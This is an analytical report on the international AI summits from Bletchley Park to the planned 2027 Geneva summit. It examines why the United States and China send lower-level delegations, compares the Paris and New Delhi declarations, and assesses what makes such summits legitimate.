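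Swiss politicians have not agreed on what the summit should deliver. The Federal Council wants partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches that last beyond the event. Rösti told a business audience in September that the most important aim was to show that Switzerland was the best place to invest in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). He had earlier welcomed international governance of AI if it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026).

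Other officials have stressed different aims. They chose the name "Geneva AI Summit" to suggest neutrality and inclusiveness, and want to promote international law and fundamental rights, according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026). Rösti has said Switzerland will press for developing countries to have a part in AI.

By October, members from every parliamentary group were calling for global AI risks to be the summit's central subject, Schurter reported in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (2026). One group of 15 submitted a motion to use the Geneva summit to start work on a legally binding agreement to control severe risks from very capable AI. The Federal Council rejected the motion in November but shared some of the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

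The council does support a separate cross-party motion asking for greater ambition and the funding to support it. In a column in *Parldigi direkt*, Andrey (2026), one of the members behind the motion, argues that the Geneva summit must produce more than a group photograph. He wants an international basis for handling extreme risks, along with standards and independent testing of models.

The Federal Council estimates that the main summit will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, which suggests a modest event. It says sponsors will have no influence over the summit's direction, agenda or political outcomes. That rule protects the summit's independence but limits what the organisers can offer companies in return for their money.

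Switzerland has no co-host, but the United Arab Emirates will hold the next summit, in 2028, and Parmelin has said that Switzerland looks forward to working with it. The UAE's role as next host may bring in one senior guest, because the next host's leader attended both the Paris summit (Modi) and the New Delhi summit (Parmelin).

It is still unclear whom the United States and China will send. The official summit page, which Switzerland published in August 2026, lists no guests from either country. In November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Rösti's preference for minimal governance should make it easier for an American delegation to attend, and a safety agenda might appeal to China. But nothing in the Swiss plans so far gives either president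 a reason to come in person rather than send a deputy.

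## Why does the United States send lower-level delegations and refuse some texts?

The United States has refused the main text of only one AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. It gave no official explanation, according to Al Jazeera's *Paris AI summit*. The best evidence of its reasons comes from American officials' speeches and from comparing the Paris text with the one the United States endorsed in New Delhi a year later.

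The president's absence needs a separate explanation because it began before the United States refused to sign. Joe Biden also stayed away, although his administration supported the summits' original purpose. Whatever a president thinks of AI regulation, he has little reason to travel when few other leaders attend and the text is already finished.

### How American policy changed

The Biden administration used the Bletchley Park summit to announce its own AI safety institute. Britain, Singapore and the European Union set up similar bodies, a trend that *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) calls the "Bletchley effect".

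Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit, and his vice president, JD Vance, announced a change of policy there on his first foreign trip in office. Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). He argued that countries would win the AI future by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety", The Washington Times (2025) reported.

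Vance also complained about foreign rules, singling out two EU laws: the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and the GDPR, which protects personal data. He said the GDPR left smaller businesses paying endless legal costs or risking massive fines, according to Law Gazette. Newsday (2025) reported that he accused foreign governments of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

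Unconfirmed press reports said that Vance's delegation left out the safety institute's staff. In June 2025 the administration turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which puts more weight on innovation and gives priority to national security, according to Singh and colleagues.

In New Delhi a year later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the US delegation, was blunter, saying "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that AI governance must be local because different peoples have different needs. He accused the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear" and doubted that the AI summits had changed much apart from their names.

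Kratsios objected to rules set above the national level, but not to all regulation. He said the public would trust AI only if governments had policies to protect people, and he favoured updating existing rules for particular industries and uses.

Much of his speech promoted American AI products. He said no country could build every part of an AI system alone, so governments should buy the best components available, preferably American ones, while their own companies developed others. He also announced a Tech Prosperity Corps, which would send volunteers to help partner countries use AI in public services. The delegation suited this purpose. It included an under secretary of state, an under secretary of commerce and the ambassador to India, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

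Trump spoke about AI in November 2026 at the Shenzhen leaders' meeting of APEC, a forum of Asia-Pacific economies. He called it "super intelligence", or SI, the term his administration has preferred since September. He described it as "almost completely good" but said it had some "bad elements" that needed careful management.

Reports differ about what Trump said next. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on the White House press pool, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". The Turkish report, Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), has "globalist regulation" instead. "Robust" regulation would include strict American laws, while "globalist" regulation would mean only international rules, which is closer to what Kratsios had rejected. In both versions,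 Trump said his government would not allow it.

### The Paris and New Delhi texts compared

The table compares the Paris statement, as published on the Canadian Prime Minister's website, with the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade.

| Subject | Paris, February 2025 (US refused) | New Delhi, February 2026 (US endorsed) |
|---|---|---|
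| International bodies | Names the UN, UNESCO, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7 and the G20 | Refers only to "existing international and other initiatives" |
| Governance | Reaffirms a commitment to start a UN dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel | Never mentions governance, and promises to respect "national sovereignty" |
| Safety | Says that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety", and commends the first two summits | Uses "secure" and "trustworthy", but never "safety" or "risk" |
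| Rights and equality | Includes human rights, gender equality and linguistic diversity | Mentions none of these, but wants AI to help "all sections of society" |
| Competition | Makes avoiding "market concentration" part of a priority | Omits market concentration, and supports affordable access and open-source applications |
| Environment | Wants AI to be "sustainable for people and the planet" | Wants AI systems to use energy efficiently |

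Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration is binding, but the New Delhi declaration emphasizes this more. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, while the Paris statement uses it once, to describe commitments from earlier summits. In the New Delhi declaration, governments also "take note" of most of the summit's initiatives, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging something without promising to support it.

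The differences match reported American objections in Paris. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, cites a Times report that the United States had insisted on a text that did not mention existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the UN. Of these, the final Paris statement left out only existential risk. The New Delhi declaration also left out the UN, and it reduced the environment to a passage on energy and natural resources.

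An unnamed official similarly told the Financial Times that the Americans disliked the Paris wording on international collaboration and multilateralism, according to The Wire. These accounts are second-hand, but they have independent support because the United States endorsed the New Delhi text, which avoided most of the points the Americans had reportedly objected to.

The administration agreed with parts of the Paris text. Vance wanted AI to raise wages and create jobs instead of replacing workers, and *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, a commentary by University of Oxford researchers, points out that the Paris statement had similar aims.

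Timing may also have mattered. The Council of the European Union, where EU governments meet, circulated the statement to its members on 7 February 2025, 18 days after Trump took office. His officials had very little time to change a text that other governments had been negotiating during his predecessor's term, whereas they had a year to prepare for the New Delhi summit.

### "Inclusivity" and the "AI Safety Commons"

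Negotiators in New Delhi softened the declaration under "external pressure", according to *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy DGA Group. Its two examples are that "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Modi's speech, is missing from the final text and that a proposed "AI Safety Commons" became the "Trusted AI Commons".

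The final text does lack the word "inclusivity" and does contain a Trusted AI Commons. But only DGA Group reports the commons' earlier name, and it does not say who applied the pressure.

Other documents show roughly when the language changed. On 9 February 2026, The Free Press Journal's *‘India AI Impact Summit 2026’ To Focus On 7 Chakras* (2026) still listed "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" and "Safe and Trusted AI" among India's seven themes for the summit. The next day, EU officials circulated a revised draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026), in which these had become "Access for Social Empowerment" and "Secure and Trusted AI". The draft also already included the Trusted AI Commons. Almost all the differences between this draft and the final declaration are corrections to the English.

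The negotiators had settled the wording at least nine days before the summit's text was due, so Kratsios's speech cannot have caused the changes. American officials may still have asked for them earlier. The new wording suited the American government, because Kratsios listed "climate or equity" among the "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that he opposed. It also suited Britain, which had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of its own institute a year before, and India, which wanted to talk about using AI. It is plausible but unproven that the United States had the words removed.

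The renaming may not have changed much in practice. *India AI Summit*, by the Indian think tank CPPR, describes the planned Trusted AI Commons as an open collection of technical safety resources, such as tests, benchmarks and methods for finding a model's weaknesses. To rebut the view that India had abandoned safety, the Carnegie Endowment published an interview with Balaraman Ravindran, a co-chair of the working group behind the commons.

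Softer wording helped to win American support. The European Union also endorsed the declaration but reportedly withheld support from some of the summit's initiatives because it thought they duplicated work at the UN, according to DGA Group.

### Britain's refusal in Paris

Britain complained that the Paris statement did too little on global governance and national security. A spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the rest, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Britain also signed other agreements at the summit, including one on sustainability, so it evidently did not share the reported American objection to environmental language.

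Downing Street denied that it was following the Trump administration and said the decision was about Britain's national interest. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body for AI companies, welcomed the decision, partly because it kept open opportunities to work with American partners. Trump had also just decided to put tariffs on imported steel and aluminium, and Britain wanted to stay on good terms with him.

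The New Delhi declaration makes Britain's explanation for refusing the Paris text harder to accept. Britain endorsed the declaration even though it contains nothing on global governance and very little on national security, which made it weaker than the Paris text by the standard the British spokesperson had set.

One possible defence is that a government can object to a vague passage on governance and still accept a text that does not address governance. Britain may also not have wanted to join a statement that its closest ally had rejected. British and American decisions on the main texts have matched at all four summits, but the first two are weak evidence because Britain was a host of both. The matches in Paris and New Delhi suggest that the American position mattered, despite the denial, but two cases cannot show how much.

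### Testing the explanations

Vance and Kratsios both spoke at length about their opposition to regulation, so it is the obvious explanation for the American refusal. But the Paris statement contained no regulations and only committed governments to discussions that might one day lead to some.

The administration is also willing to regulate AI for its own purposes. A few days before Trump's speech in Shenzhen, it moved to limit several countries' ability to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). It seems to object mainly to rules that would slow American companies.

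That makes the protection of American companies a better explanation. Kratsios said that the leading American AI platforms had a billion users, more than three quarters of them outside the United States, so foreign rules could affect most of their users. A promise to avoid "market concentration" was also unlikely to appeal to the government of the country with the largest AI companies, and the New Delhi text left that promise out. But the United States endorsed the New Delhi text even though it encouraged open-source AI, which DGA Group describes as dominated by Chinese labs. Commercial interest also does not explain why American officials would object to mentioning the UN.

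The Trump administration appears to tolerate international meetings and voluntary texts, but to reject international bodies with a role in governing AI. A general dislike of multilateral bodies would explain that rejection, and the administration has criticised many such organisations and withdrawn from several, as Brookings notes in its analysis of the New Delhi summit. But a government that disliked all multilateral cooperation would probably also have refused the New Delhi declaration, which calls for "further international cooperation" and has a UN agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development, among its endorsers. Trump also attended the APEC meeting in person. According to Anadolu Agency, he expected to see Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin there. No AI summit has offered him a similar opportunity.

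The administration prefers deals with single countries. During the New Delhi summit, American and Indian officials signed an "AI Opportunity Partnership" and a declaration on supply chains, Gulf Today (2026) reported. The two governments promised an approach to AI that was "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to the Oman Observer. This wording is much closer to Vance's than anything in the summit's own declaration is.

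The United States still endorsed the wider text, which came out a day after its deal with India. The preference for bilateral deals therefore explains the choice of delegates in New Delhi better than it explains the refusal in Paris. An under secretary can sign a partnership or promote exports. Vice President Vance's job in Paris was to tell the world that American policy had changed.

No single explanation covers the whole record, but the wording of the texts and US relations with the hosts together come close. The United States refused the Paris statement, which gave the UN a role in AI governance and included aims on markets, equality and the environment that the administration opposed or thought harmful to American companies. It endorsed the New Delhi text, which dropped or softened nearly all of this. Since the same administration made both decisions, the wording probably accounts for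 much of the difference, but better relations with India than with Europe may also have helped.

### Is the refusal in America's interest?

The administration has a reasonable case. Kratsios argued that a focus on speculative risks "entrenches incumbents". Strict rules can do this, because large companies can afford lawyers that start-ups cannot. Vance made a similar complaint about the GDPR. Kratsios also compared AI to nuclear power, whose potential he said the world had left unrealised for decades. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, praised Vance for rejecting the European approach of restricting a technology as a precaution.

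Kratsios also told governments that putting their own people first did not mean joining efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". There is some evidence for the first charge, since several companies had still not published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul. The second is weaker, because a text that creates no legal duty takes away very little self-determination. A government that thinks such a text is purely symbolic also loses little by endorsing it.

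A better argument for refusing is that voluntary texts can lead to permanent institutions. The Paris statement reaffirmed the commitment to start the UN's Global Dialogue, and the Dialogue met 17 months later. The Dialogue cannot make American law, but a government that opposed its creation had a reason not to endorse a text supporting it.

The case for local rules is strongest for AI used in settings such as schools and hospitals, where needs differ between countries, and weakest for the dangers that led Britain to start the summits. Someone could use a model from one country to attack computer networks in another, and neither country could prevent this through its own rules alone. RUSI's commentary argues that cooperation on such dangers realistically needs American support. It suggests separating these dangers from the summits' wider agenda, because a narrow agreement on the security of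 the most advanced models would threaten Vance's policies much less than broad regulation would.

Refusing could also reduce the United States' influence over the rules its companies face abroad. Those companies have to follow local law wherever they operate, and by Kratsios's own figures most of their users are foreign. If American officials stay out of early discussions, others will choose the definitions and tests that later become part of the law.

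So far there is little sign of this disadvantage at the AI summits. The EU laws that Vance criticised came from European institutions in which the United States has no vote, so endorsing the Paris statement would not have changed them. In November 2025, nine months after his speech, the European Commission proposed amendments to its AI Act to reduce bureaucracy and promote innovation, according to Singh and colleagues. The US refusal did not prevent European policy from moving in the direction Vance wanted, though he may have had nothing to do with the change.

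The United States' willingness to refuse a text may even have increased its influence over the next one. India, the next summit's host, wanted broad support and delayed the declaration's release by a day to collect more endorsements, the Oman Observer reported. A host that wants broad support has a strong reason to accommodate a government that refused the previous summit's text.

The United States is more likely to lose influence at meetings where it sends no officials. DGA Group expected Chinese but not American delegations at conferences in Singapore and Shanghai later in 2026, where officials, researchers and companies would discuss the safety and security of AI models. If participants there agree on how to test a model, American companies may eventually have to pass tests that their government did not help design.

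## Why does China send envoys and vice ministers?

China sent vice ministers of science and technology to Bletchley Park and New Delhi, and a vice premier to Paris. The Paris delegation was the unusual one, and it followed an agreement between Xi and Emmanuel Macron. The small delegation in New Delhi drew attention because people compared it with the one in Paris a year earlier.

### The invitation to Bletchley Park

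In September 2023 James Cleverly, then the British foreign secretary, confirmed that Britain had invited China to its AI safety summit, despite a row about alleged spying in parliament. He argued that Britain could not protect its people from AI risks if it excluded a leading country in the technology, according to HuffPost UK. Iain Duncan Smith, a former leader of the governing Conservative Party, wanted China kept out because it was not part of the "free world", and thought engaging with it made Britain look weak.

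Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, wrote to him asking him to reconsider inviting China. *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (Chatham House, 2023) notes that she wanted Britain to work with its allies instead. The Independent reported that she also argued that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control" and that no reasonable person expected China to honour anything agreed at such a summit.

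Six days before the summit, Sunak said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that no AI strategy could be serious without at least trying to involve all the leading AI powers. China had accepted its invitation, but Sunak could not say with "100% certainty" that it would attend, according to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023).

CADE's *UK defends decision to invite China to upcoming AI safety summit* reports that the UK invited China to only parts of the Bletchley summit. Vice minister Wu Zhaohui attended with a group of academics. China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day and, like every other country there, agreed to support the scientific report on AI risks, according to the UK Government's *'State of the Science' Report* (2023).

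China did not back the second day's plan for testing AI models. Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, had said the day before that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions for "like-minded countries". China's science ministry declined to say why China had not backed the plan and referred questions about the day's arrangements to the British, according to the Reuters report in Kontan.

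Sunak (2023) said in his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, that some people had opposed inviting China and others had thought it would never agree to anything, and that "Both were wrong". The second group was certainly wrong, but Truss had predicted that China would break its word, and the declaration contains so few specific promises that it hardly tests her prediction. The scientific report was more specific, and Chinese scientists helped with it. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on its advisory panel, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*.

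Sending a vice minister to this summit was sensible. Senior members of Britain's governing party opposed inviting China, and Britain had not offered China a place in every session. Being kept out of the leaders' meeting would have embarrassed Beijing much more if it had sent a vice premier.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced his own proposal for governing AI, the Global AI Governance Initiative, on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the summit. He presented it at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting in Beijing for countries involved in China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's ambassador to the UN sent it to the secretary-general five days later, as the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) records. Wu then presented it to delegates at Bletchley Park, according to China Daily.

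The Chinese foreign ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) has much in common with what Britain wanted. China proposes testing AI systems according to their level of risk, keeping AI under human control and preventing terrorists from misusing it.

Other passages reflect China's complaints about the West. China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The second phrase probably refers to American limits on selling advanced chips to China. China also wants countries to respect each other's sovereignty and opposes using AI to interfere in another country's internal affairs.

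China prefers to set international rules through the United Nations. In the initiative, it supports talks "within the United Nations framework" on an institution to govern AI, and asks for developing countries to have more say. At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, one of the Communist Party's seven most senior leaders, praised the UN's work on nuclear and biological risks and said it should have a similar central role in AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*.

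China has practical reasons to prefer UN meetings open to all members, since nobody can exclude it from them, whereas a summit's host can leave it out of a session. The organisers of the Seoul summit, which followed Bletchley Park, did not invite China to the leaders' session. In November 2024 the United States held the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes. China was not among the ten founding members, although some Chinese experts joined part of the meeting, according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from Stanford University's DigiChina project.

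The UN also suits China because most members are developing countries, whose support China seeks. And the initiative calls for decisions by consensus, which would let any country, including China, block a rule it disliked.

If Beijing regards the UN as the right place to set AI rules, it has little reason to send its leaders to a summit outside the UN. But this preference was already public when China sent a vice premier to Paris, so it cannot fully explain the rank of its delegates.

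### The envoy to Paris

When Xi visited France in May 2024, the two governments issued a joint declaration on AI. According to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, China said it was willing to take part in the French summit and its preparations, and invited France to a high-level meeting on AI governance in return. Both governments said international cooperation on governing AI would rely on work at the UN.

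The following February, China announced that Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing would attend as Xi's special envoy. Foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian called this "a concrete step in implementing the consensus reached by the two leaders", in a briefing translated in Geopolitechs' *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit*. Macron met Zhang on the summit's first day and thanked Xi for sending a representative, according to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025).

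The joint declaration gave China a reason to be seen taking part, but did not specify its representative's rank. The timing may have helped, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model in January and China could present itself as a leading AI power. The subject may also have suited Zhang, who was responsible for industry and information technology. Geopolitechs describes him as seeing AI mainly as a way to improve manufacturing, and France had designed its summit to attract investment and promote the technology.

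Zhang belonged to the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials, but China could have sent someone more senior. Ding, who was in charge of science and technology policy and had been in Davos three weeks earlier, belonged to the Politburo's seven-member Standing Committee.

Despite Zhang's rank, the government delegation was "quite low-key", according to an attendee writing in Geopolitechs. The main Chinese news came from researchers, who launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at an official side event on 11 February. They presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

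The association is a network of eight existing bodies, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks linked to the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues conclude that its main job is to represent China in international discussions. Some of its members test AI models, but the association itself does not appear to. As of June 2025, it had no visible staff or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Its website was only in English. Its Chinese name puts "Development" before "Safety", the reverse of the order in its English name.

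China's exclusion from the network of institutes probably partly explains when the association was launched. China had no official institute when the network formed, which gave the organisers an easy reason to leave it out. DigiChina suggests that Chinese officials may also have feared announcing an institute and then not being invited. Launching the association in Paris made it harder to argue that China had nobody to send.

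Some of the people involved have worried about AI for years. Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist at Tsinghua, told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that humanity would be "eliminated" if it did nothing about the risks. At the launch, the association proposed "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. This went further than the Chinese government had at Seoul, where it did not endorse the ministers' statement on risk thresholds. But how much authority the association has is unclear. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, said it had government support. Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish which department had given that support.

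### The small delegation in New Delhi

A year later China sent Chen Jiachang, another vice minister of science and technology, to New Delhi. IAPS found that his smaller delegation gave fewer public speeches than Zhang's and mostly repeated existing positions. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, described China as "all but absent".

China's delegation had a low profile, but it was involved in drafting the summit's final documents. Chen spoke at the plenary and met representatives of other countries, and officials from the foreign ministry and the embassy also attended. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University was China's expert in one of the summit's working groups. According to I-AIIG (2026), the university's institute for AI governance, he took part in several rounds of talks before the summit and made detailed recommendations on the final documents.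 China then endorsed the declaration.

Part of the contrast with Paris exists because China launched the association there, which it could do only once. Without the launch, the Paris delegation would also have looked quiet for its rank. Three explanations could account for the rest of the contrast.

Lunar New Year fell on 17 February 2026, a day after the summit opened. The clash should reduce the number of officials, researchers and executives who travel, but have little effect on work done beforehand. This fits the evidence fairly well, since the delegation was small but Liang had been active in the preparations. IAPS also suggests the holiday as a possible reason for China's lower profile.

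But China had also sent a vice minister to Bletchley Park in November, when no holiday clashed with the summit, so the holiday is not needed to explain Chen's rank. It also does not explain why those who did travel had so little to announce. If the holiday was the main problem in New Delhi, China should send a larger delegation to the Geneva summit in June 2027.

**Rivalry with India** may explain China's limited presence at India's summit. The two countries' troops fought on their disputed border in 2020, and they compete for influence among developing countries. China attended quietly and endorsed the declaration, which suggests it wanted to avoid adding to India's prestige but not to spoil the summit, since it could have stayed away or refused to endorse the text. DGA Group reads the limited Chinese presence as a sign of growing competition over AI. According to IAPS, Chinese media also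 played down India as a competitor, pointing to its shortages of energy and highly skilled AI researchers.

Relations were improving at the time, however. Modi had visited China in August 2025. Pratik Mathur, India's consul general in Shanghai, told Chinese readers that China's decision to attend showed "growing positive momentum", NDTV reported, though as an Indian diplomat he had every reason to say so. China had also sent a vice premier to the Paris summit, which Modi co-chaired. Rivalry may have made Beijing less willing to do Modi a favour, but there is no direct evidence that it lowered the delegation's rank.

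Beijing may be saving its news for the World AI Conference, which China holds in Shanghai every July. The timing of its announcements in 2026 fits this explanation. In New Delhi, Chen promoted the conference but did not mention WAICO, the international AI organisation that China had proposed the year before. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) reports that Xi opened the Shanghai conference in July 2026, attending in person for the first time. He announced a package of aid for developing countries, a day after governments signed the agreement to establish WAICO, according to *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (bne IntelliNews, 2026).

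This timing is suggestive, but it does not prove that China held anything back. The aid and the agreement may not have been ready in February. China also had its own conference in 2025, yet it allowed the association to launch in Paris five months before that conference. Even if China was saving announcements, it could have sent someone senior to give an ordinary speech.

The three explanations are compatible. The holiday best explains the size of the delegation, and the Shanghai conference best explains its lack of news. Chen's rank may need no special explanation. Zhang went to Paris after Xi and Macron had made a joint declaration, but the science ministry's account of Chen's trip, republished by I-AIIG, mentions no similar understanding with Modi. Without one, China sent an official of the same rank as the one it sent to Bletchley Park.

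China's leaders attend AI meetings when China hosts them. Premier Li Qiang opened the Shanghai conference in 2024, according to China Daily's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024), and Xi opened it in 2026. In Shanghai, China chooses the guests and the subject, and foreign leaders come to meet Xi, who would be one guest among many at another country's summit. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that he was photographed with visiting heads of state and government at the 2026 opening.

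### The message to developing countries

Whatever their rank, Chinese delegates have made a similar appeal to developing countries. At Bletchley Park, Wu asked for these countries to have more representation in AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. In Davos, Ding warned that AI must not become a "game for the rich". In New Delhi, Chen promised to support AI development in the Global South and to carry out a UN resolution on helping countries build their AI skills and institutions.

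This message suits governments that have no frontier AI company to regulate. They have more use for training, affordable models and a say in the rules than for an agreement on testing the most advanced systems. China also offers them open-source models, which they can download and adapt without depending on a foreign provider's service.

China presents its attendance as proof that it is a responsible power. Lin said Zhang's visit to Paris would show China's "responsible attitude as a major country in the field of AI", The Washington Times reported. The American refusal to endorse the Paris statement then made it easier for China to contrast itself with the United States. Three days after the summit, China Daily (2025) quoted analysts who thought the refusal made Xi's initiative more relevant.

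For this purpose, endorsing the text matters more than sending a senior official. But a low-ranking delegation has less to offer the governments China wants to impress. In New Delhi, the Americans announced specific programmes for developing countries, while Chen mostly repeated general promises. A president or minister who wanted help from China had a better reason to go to Shanghai in July than to New Delhi.

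### How much does this support cost China?

Critics can reasonably object that China has supported global governance mainly where it requires little of China. The only main summit text China did not endorse, from Seoul, was the one that committed governments to work on thresholds for severe risks. Supporting a UN institution also carries little risk for China while the United States rejects global governance of AI, because such an institution is unlikely to gain much power over either country without American agreement.

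The association has the same weakness. Singer and colleagues point out that it lets China join international discussions without imposing binding safety requirements on Chinese developers. They think the government backed it mainly to gain a place in those discussions, and that its more immediate priority was using AI for economic growth.

China has nevertheless done more at home than the summit texts required. Its 2023 rules for generative AI make companies assess their systems before releasing them to the public, though mainly to prevent politically sensitive content. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, endorsed voluntary safety commitments from an industry alliance. A state think tank then asked them for details of their safety teams and tests. The government's revised national emergency plan, published in February 2025, included AI safety among the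 risks officials should monitor.

Some of this may have come from the summits. The companies' pledges resemble those AI developers made at Seoul, and Singer and colleagues see them as an example of international ideas spreading inside China. But Concordia AI notes that the Seoul pledges put more emphasis on defining critical risk thresholds. These thresholds are the most demanding part of the Seoul pledges, because a company must not develop or release a model if it cannot keep the risks below them. The Chinese association has called for thresholds too, but it has no power to stop a company. If the Chinese government endorsed thresholds and applied them to its own developers, that would be much stronger evidence of commitment than sending another vice premier.

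## What makes a summit legitimate, and how could attendance affect it?

If a president sends a vice minister to a summit, the summit loses legitimacy only if legitimacy depends on who attends. Scholars disagree about what it depends on, and they use the word in two senses. A body has normative legitimacy if it deserves support on moral or political grounds, and perceived legitimacy if governments, experts or the public believe it deserves support. A summit can have one without the other, since it might do useful work that nobody respects or win wide respect while achieving very little.

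Surveys can measure whether people see a summit as legitimate, but they cannot show whether those people are right. Philosophical arguments can address that question, but even a convincing argument that a summit needs American consent to be legitimate would not show that people in Brazil or Japan think less of a summit without it.

### The right to rule

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, proposed a normative standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the UN Security Council. In their view, a legitimate body has the right to rule, which means issuing rules and penalizing those who break them or rewarding those who follow them. Those under the rules then have a reason to comply that does not depend on the merits of each rule. For example, club members who have agreed to the club's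 rules have a reason to follow even the ones they find pointless.

Buchanan and Keohane reject the simplest standard, that a body is legitimate if states have consented to it, because many states abuse their own citizens and so have no legitimacy to pass on. Requiring every state's consent would also give tyrannies a veto. The consent of democracies counts for more, but it isn't enough either. Staying out of the WTO would harm a weak democracy so much that its consent is not really voluntary, and democratic governments tend to neglect the interests of foreigners.

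Their own proposal, the Complex Standard, has three parts:

- Democratic states should consent to the body on a continuing basis. This is a strong presumption, not a strict condition, and a few democracies may stay out. Switzerland joined the UN only in 2002.
- The body should not persist in violating the most basic human rights, should provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better, and should behave roughly as its stated goals and procedures require.
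- Outsiders should be able to get the information they need to check all this, and to challenge the body's goals and the terms on which it answers for its conduct.

An AI summit fits the definition badly, because it issues no rules and nobody is penalised for ignoring its texts. No government has a reason to follow the Bletchley Declaration merely because a summit produced it. The organisers don't claim a right to rule, but they do ask governments for time, money and political backing, so we can still ask the weaker question of whether the summit deserves these more than some other meeting does.

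Much of Buchanan and Keohane's standard is useful for judging a summit's legitimacy. They point out that governments may all agree that they need some institution but disagree about which one. The test of comparative benefit therefore applies directly to summits, since governments can also discuss AI at the UN. The test of openness applies too, because outsiders still cannot establish who led the Chinese delegation at Seoul.

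Under this standard, the United States' refusal to endorse a text counts against a summit, though not decisively, because the United States is a democracy. China is not, so its refusal would matter only if the summit achieved less as a result. Many governments would object to discounting China's consent in this way, which is awkward for a standard meant to win agreement among people with different moral views. A representative's rank makes no difference under the standard, so a vice minister with instructions to agree gives the same consent as a president.

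### Participation, process and results

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf devised a simpler scheme for the European Union. Input legitimacy comes from democratic participation by the people, and output legitimacy comes from solving problems for them (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019, *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*). Vivien Schmidt later added "throughput", the quality of the process between the two, such as whether officials are competent, open and accountable. At a summit, input is roughly the guest list, throughput is the drafting and discussion, and output is whatever changes afterwards.

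Scharpf was writing about a body with laws and an elected parliament. Governments, not citizens, take part in an AI summit, and some of those governments never faced a fair election. It is also hard to tell which results a summit produced. If a company publishes a safety framework after promising one at the Seoul summit, it may be keeping its promise, preparing for a new law or reassuring customers.

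Throughput is easier to apply to a summit, because the host controls most of it. If a host invited every country but showed most of them the text only when it was finished, attendance would be high even though most governments had no influence.

Dellmuth and colleagues argue that scholars too often equate good procedure with democracy and good results with effectiveness. Procedures can also be efficient or fair, and results can also be democratic, as when an organisation monitors elections. By this reasoning, a small summit of governments and leading scientists might score well on expertise but badly on fairness, and a single judgement of its "input" would hide the difference.

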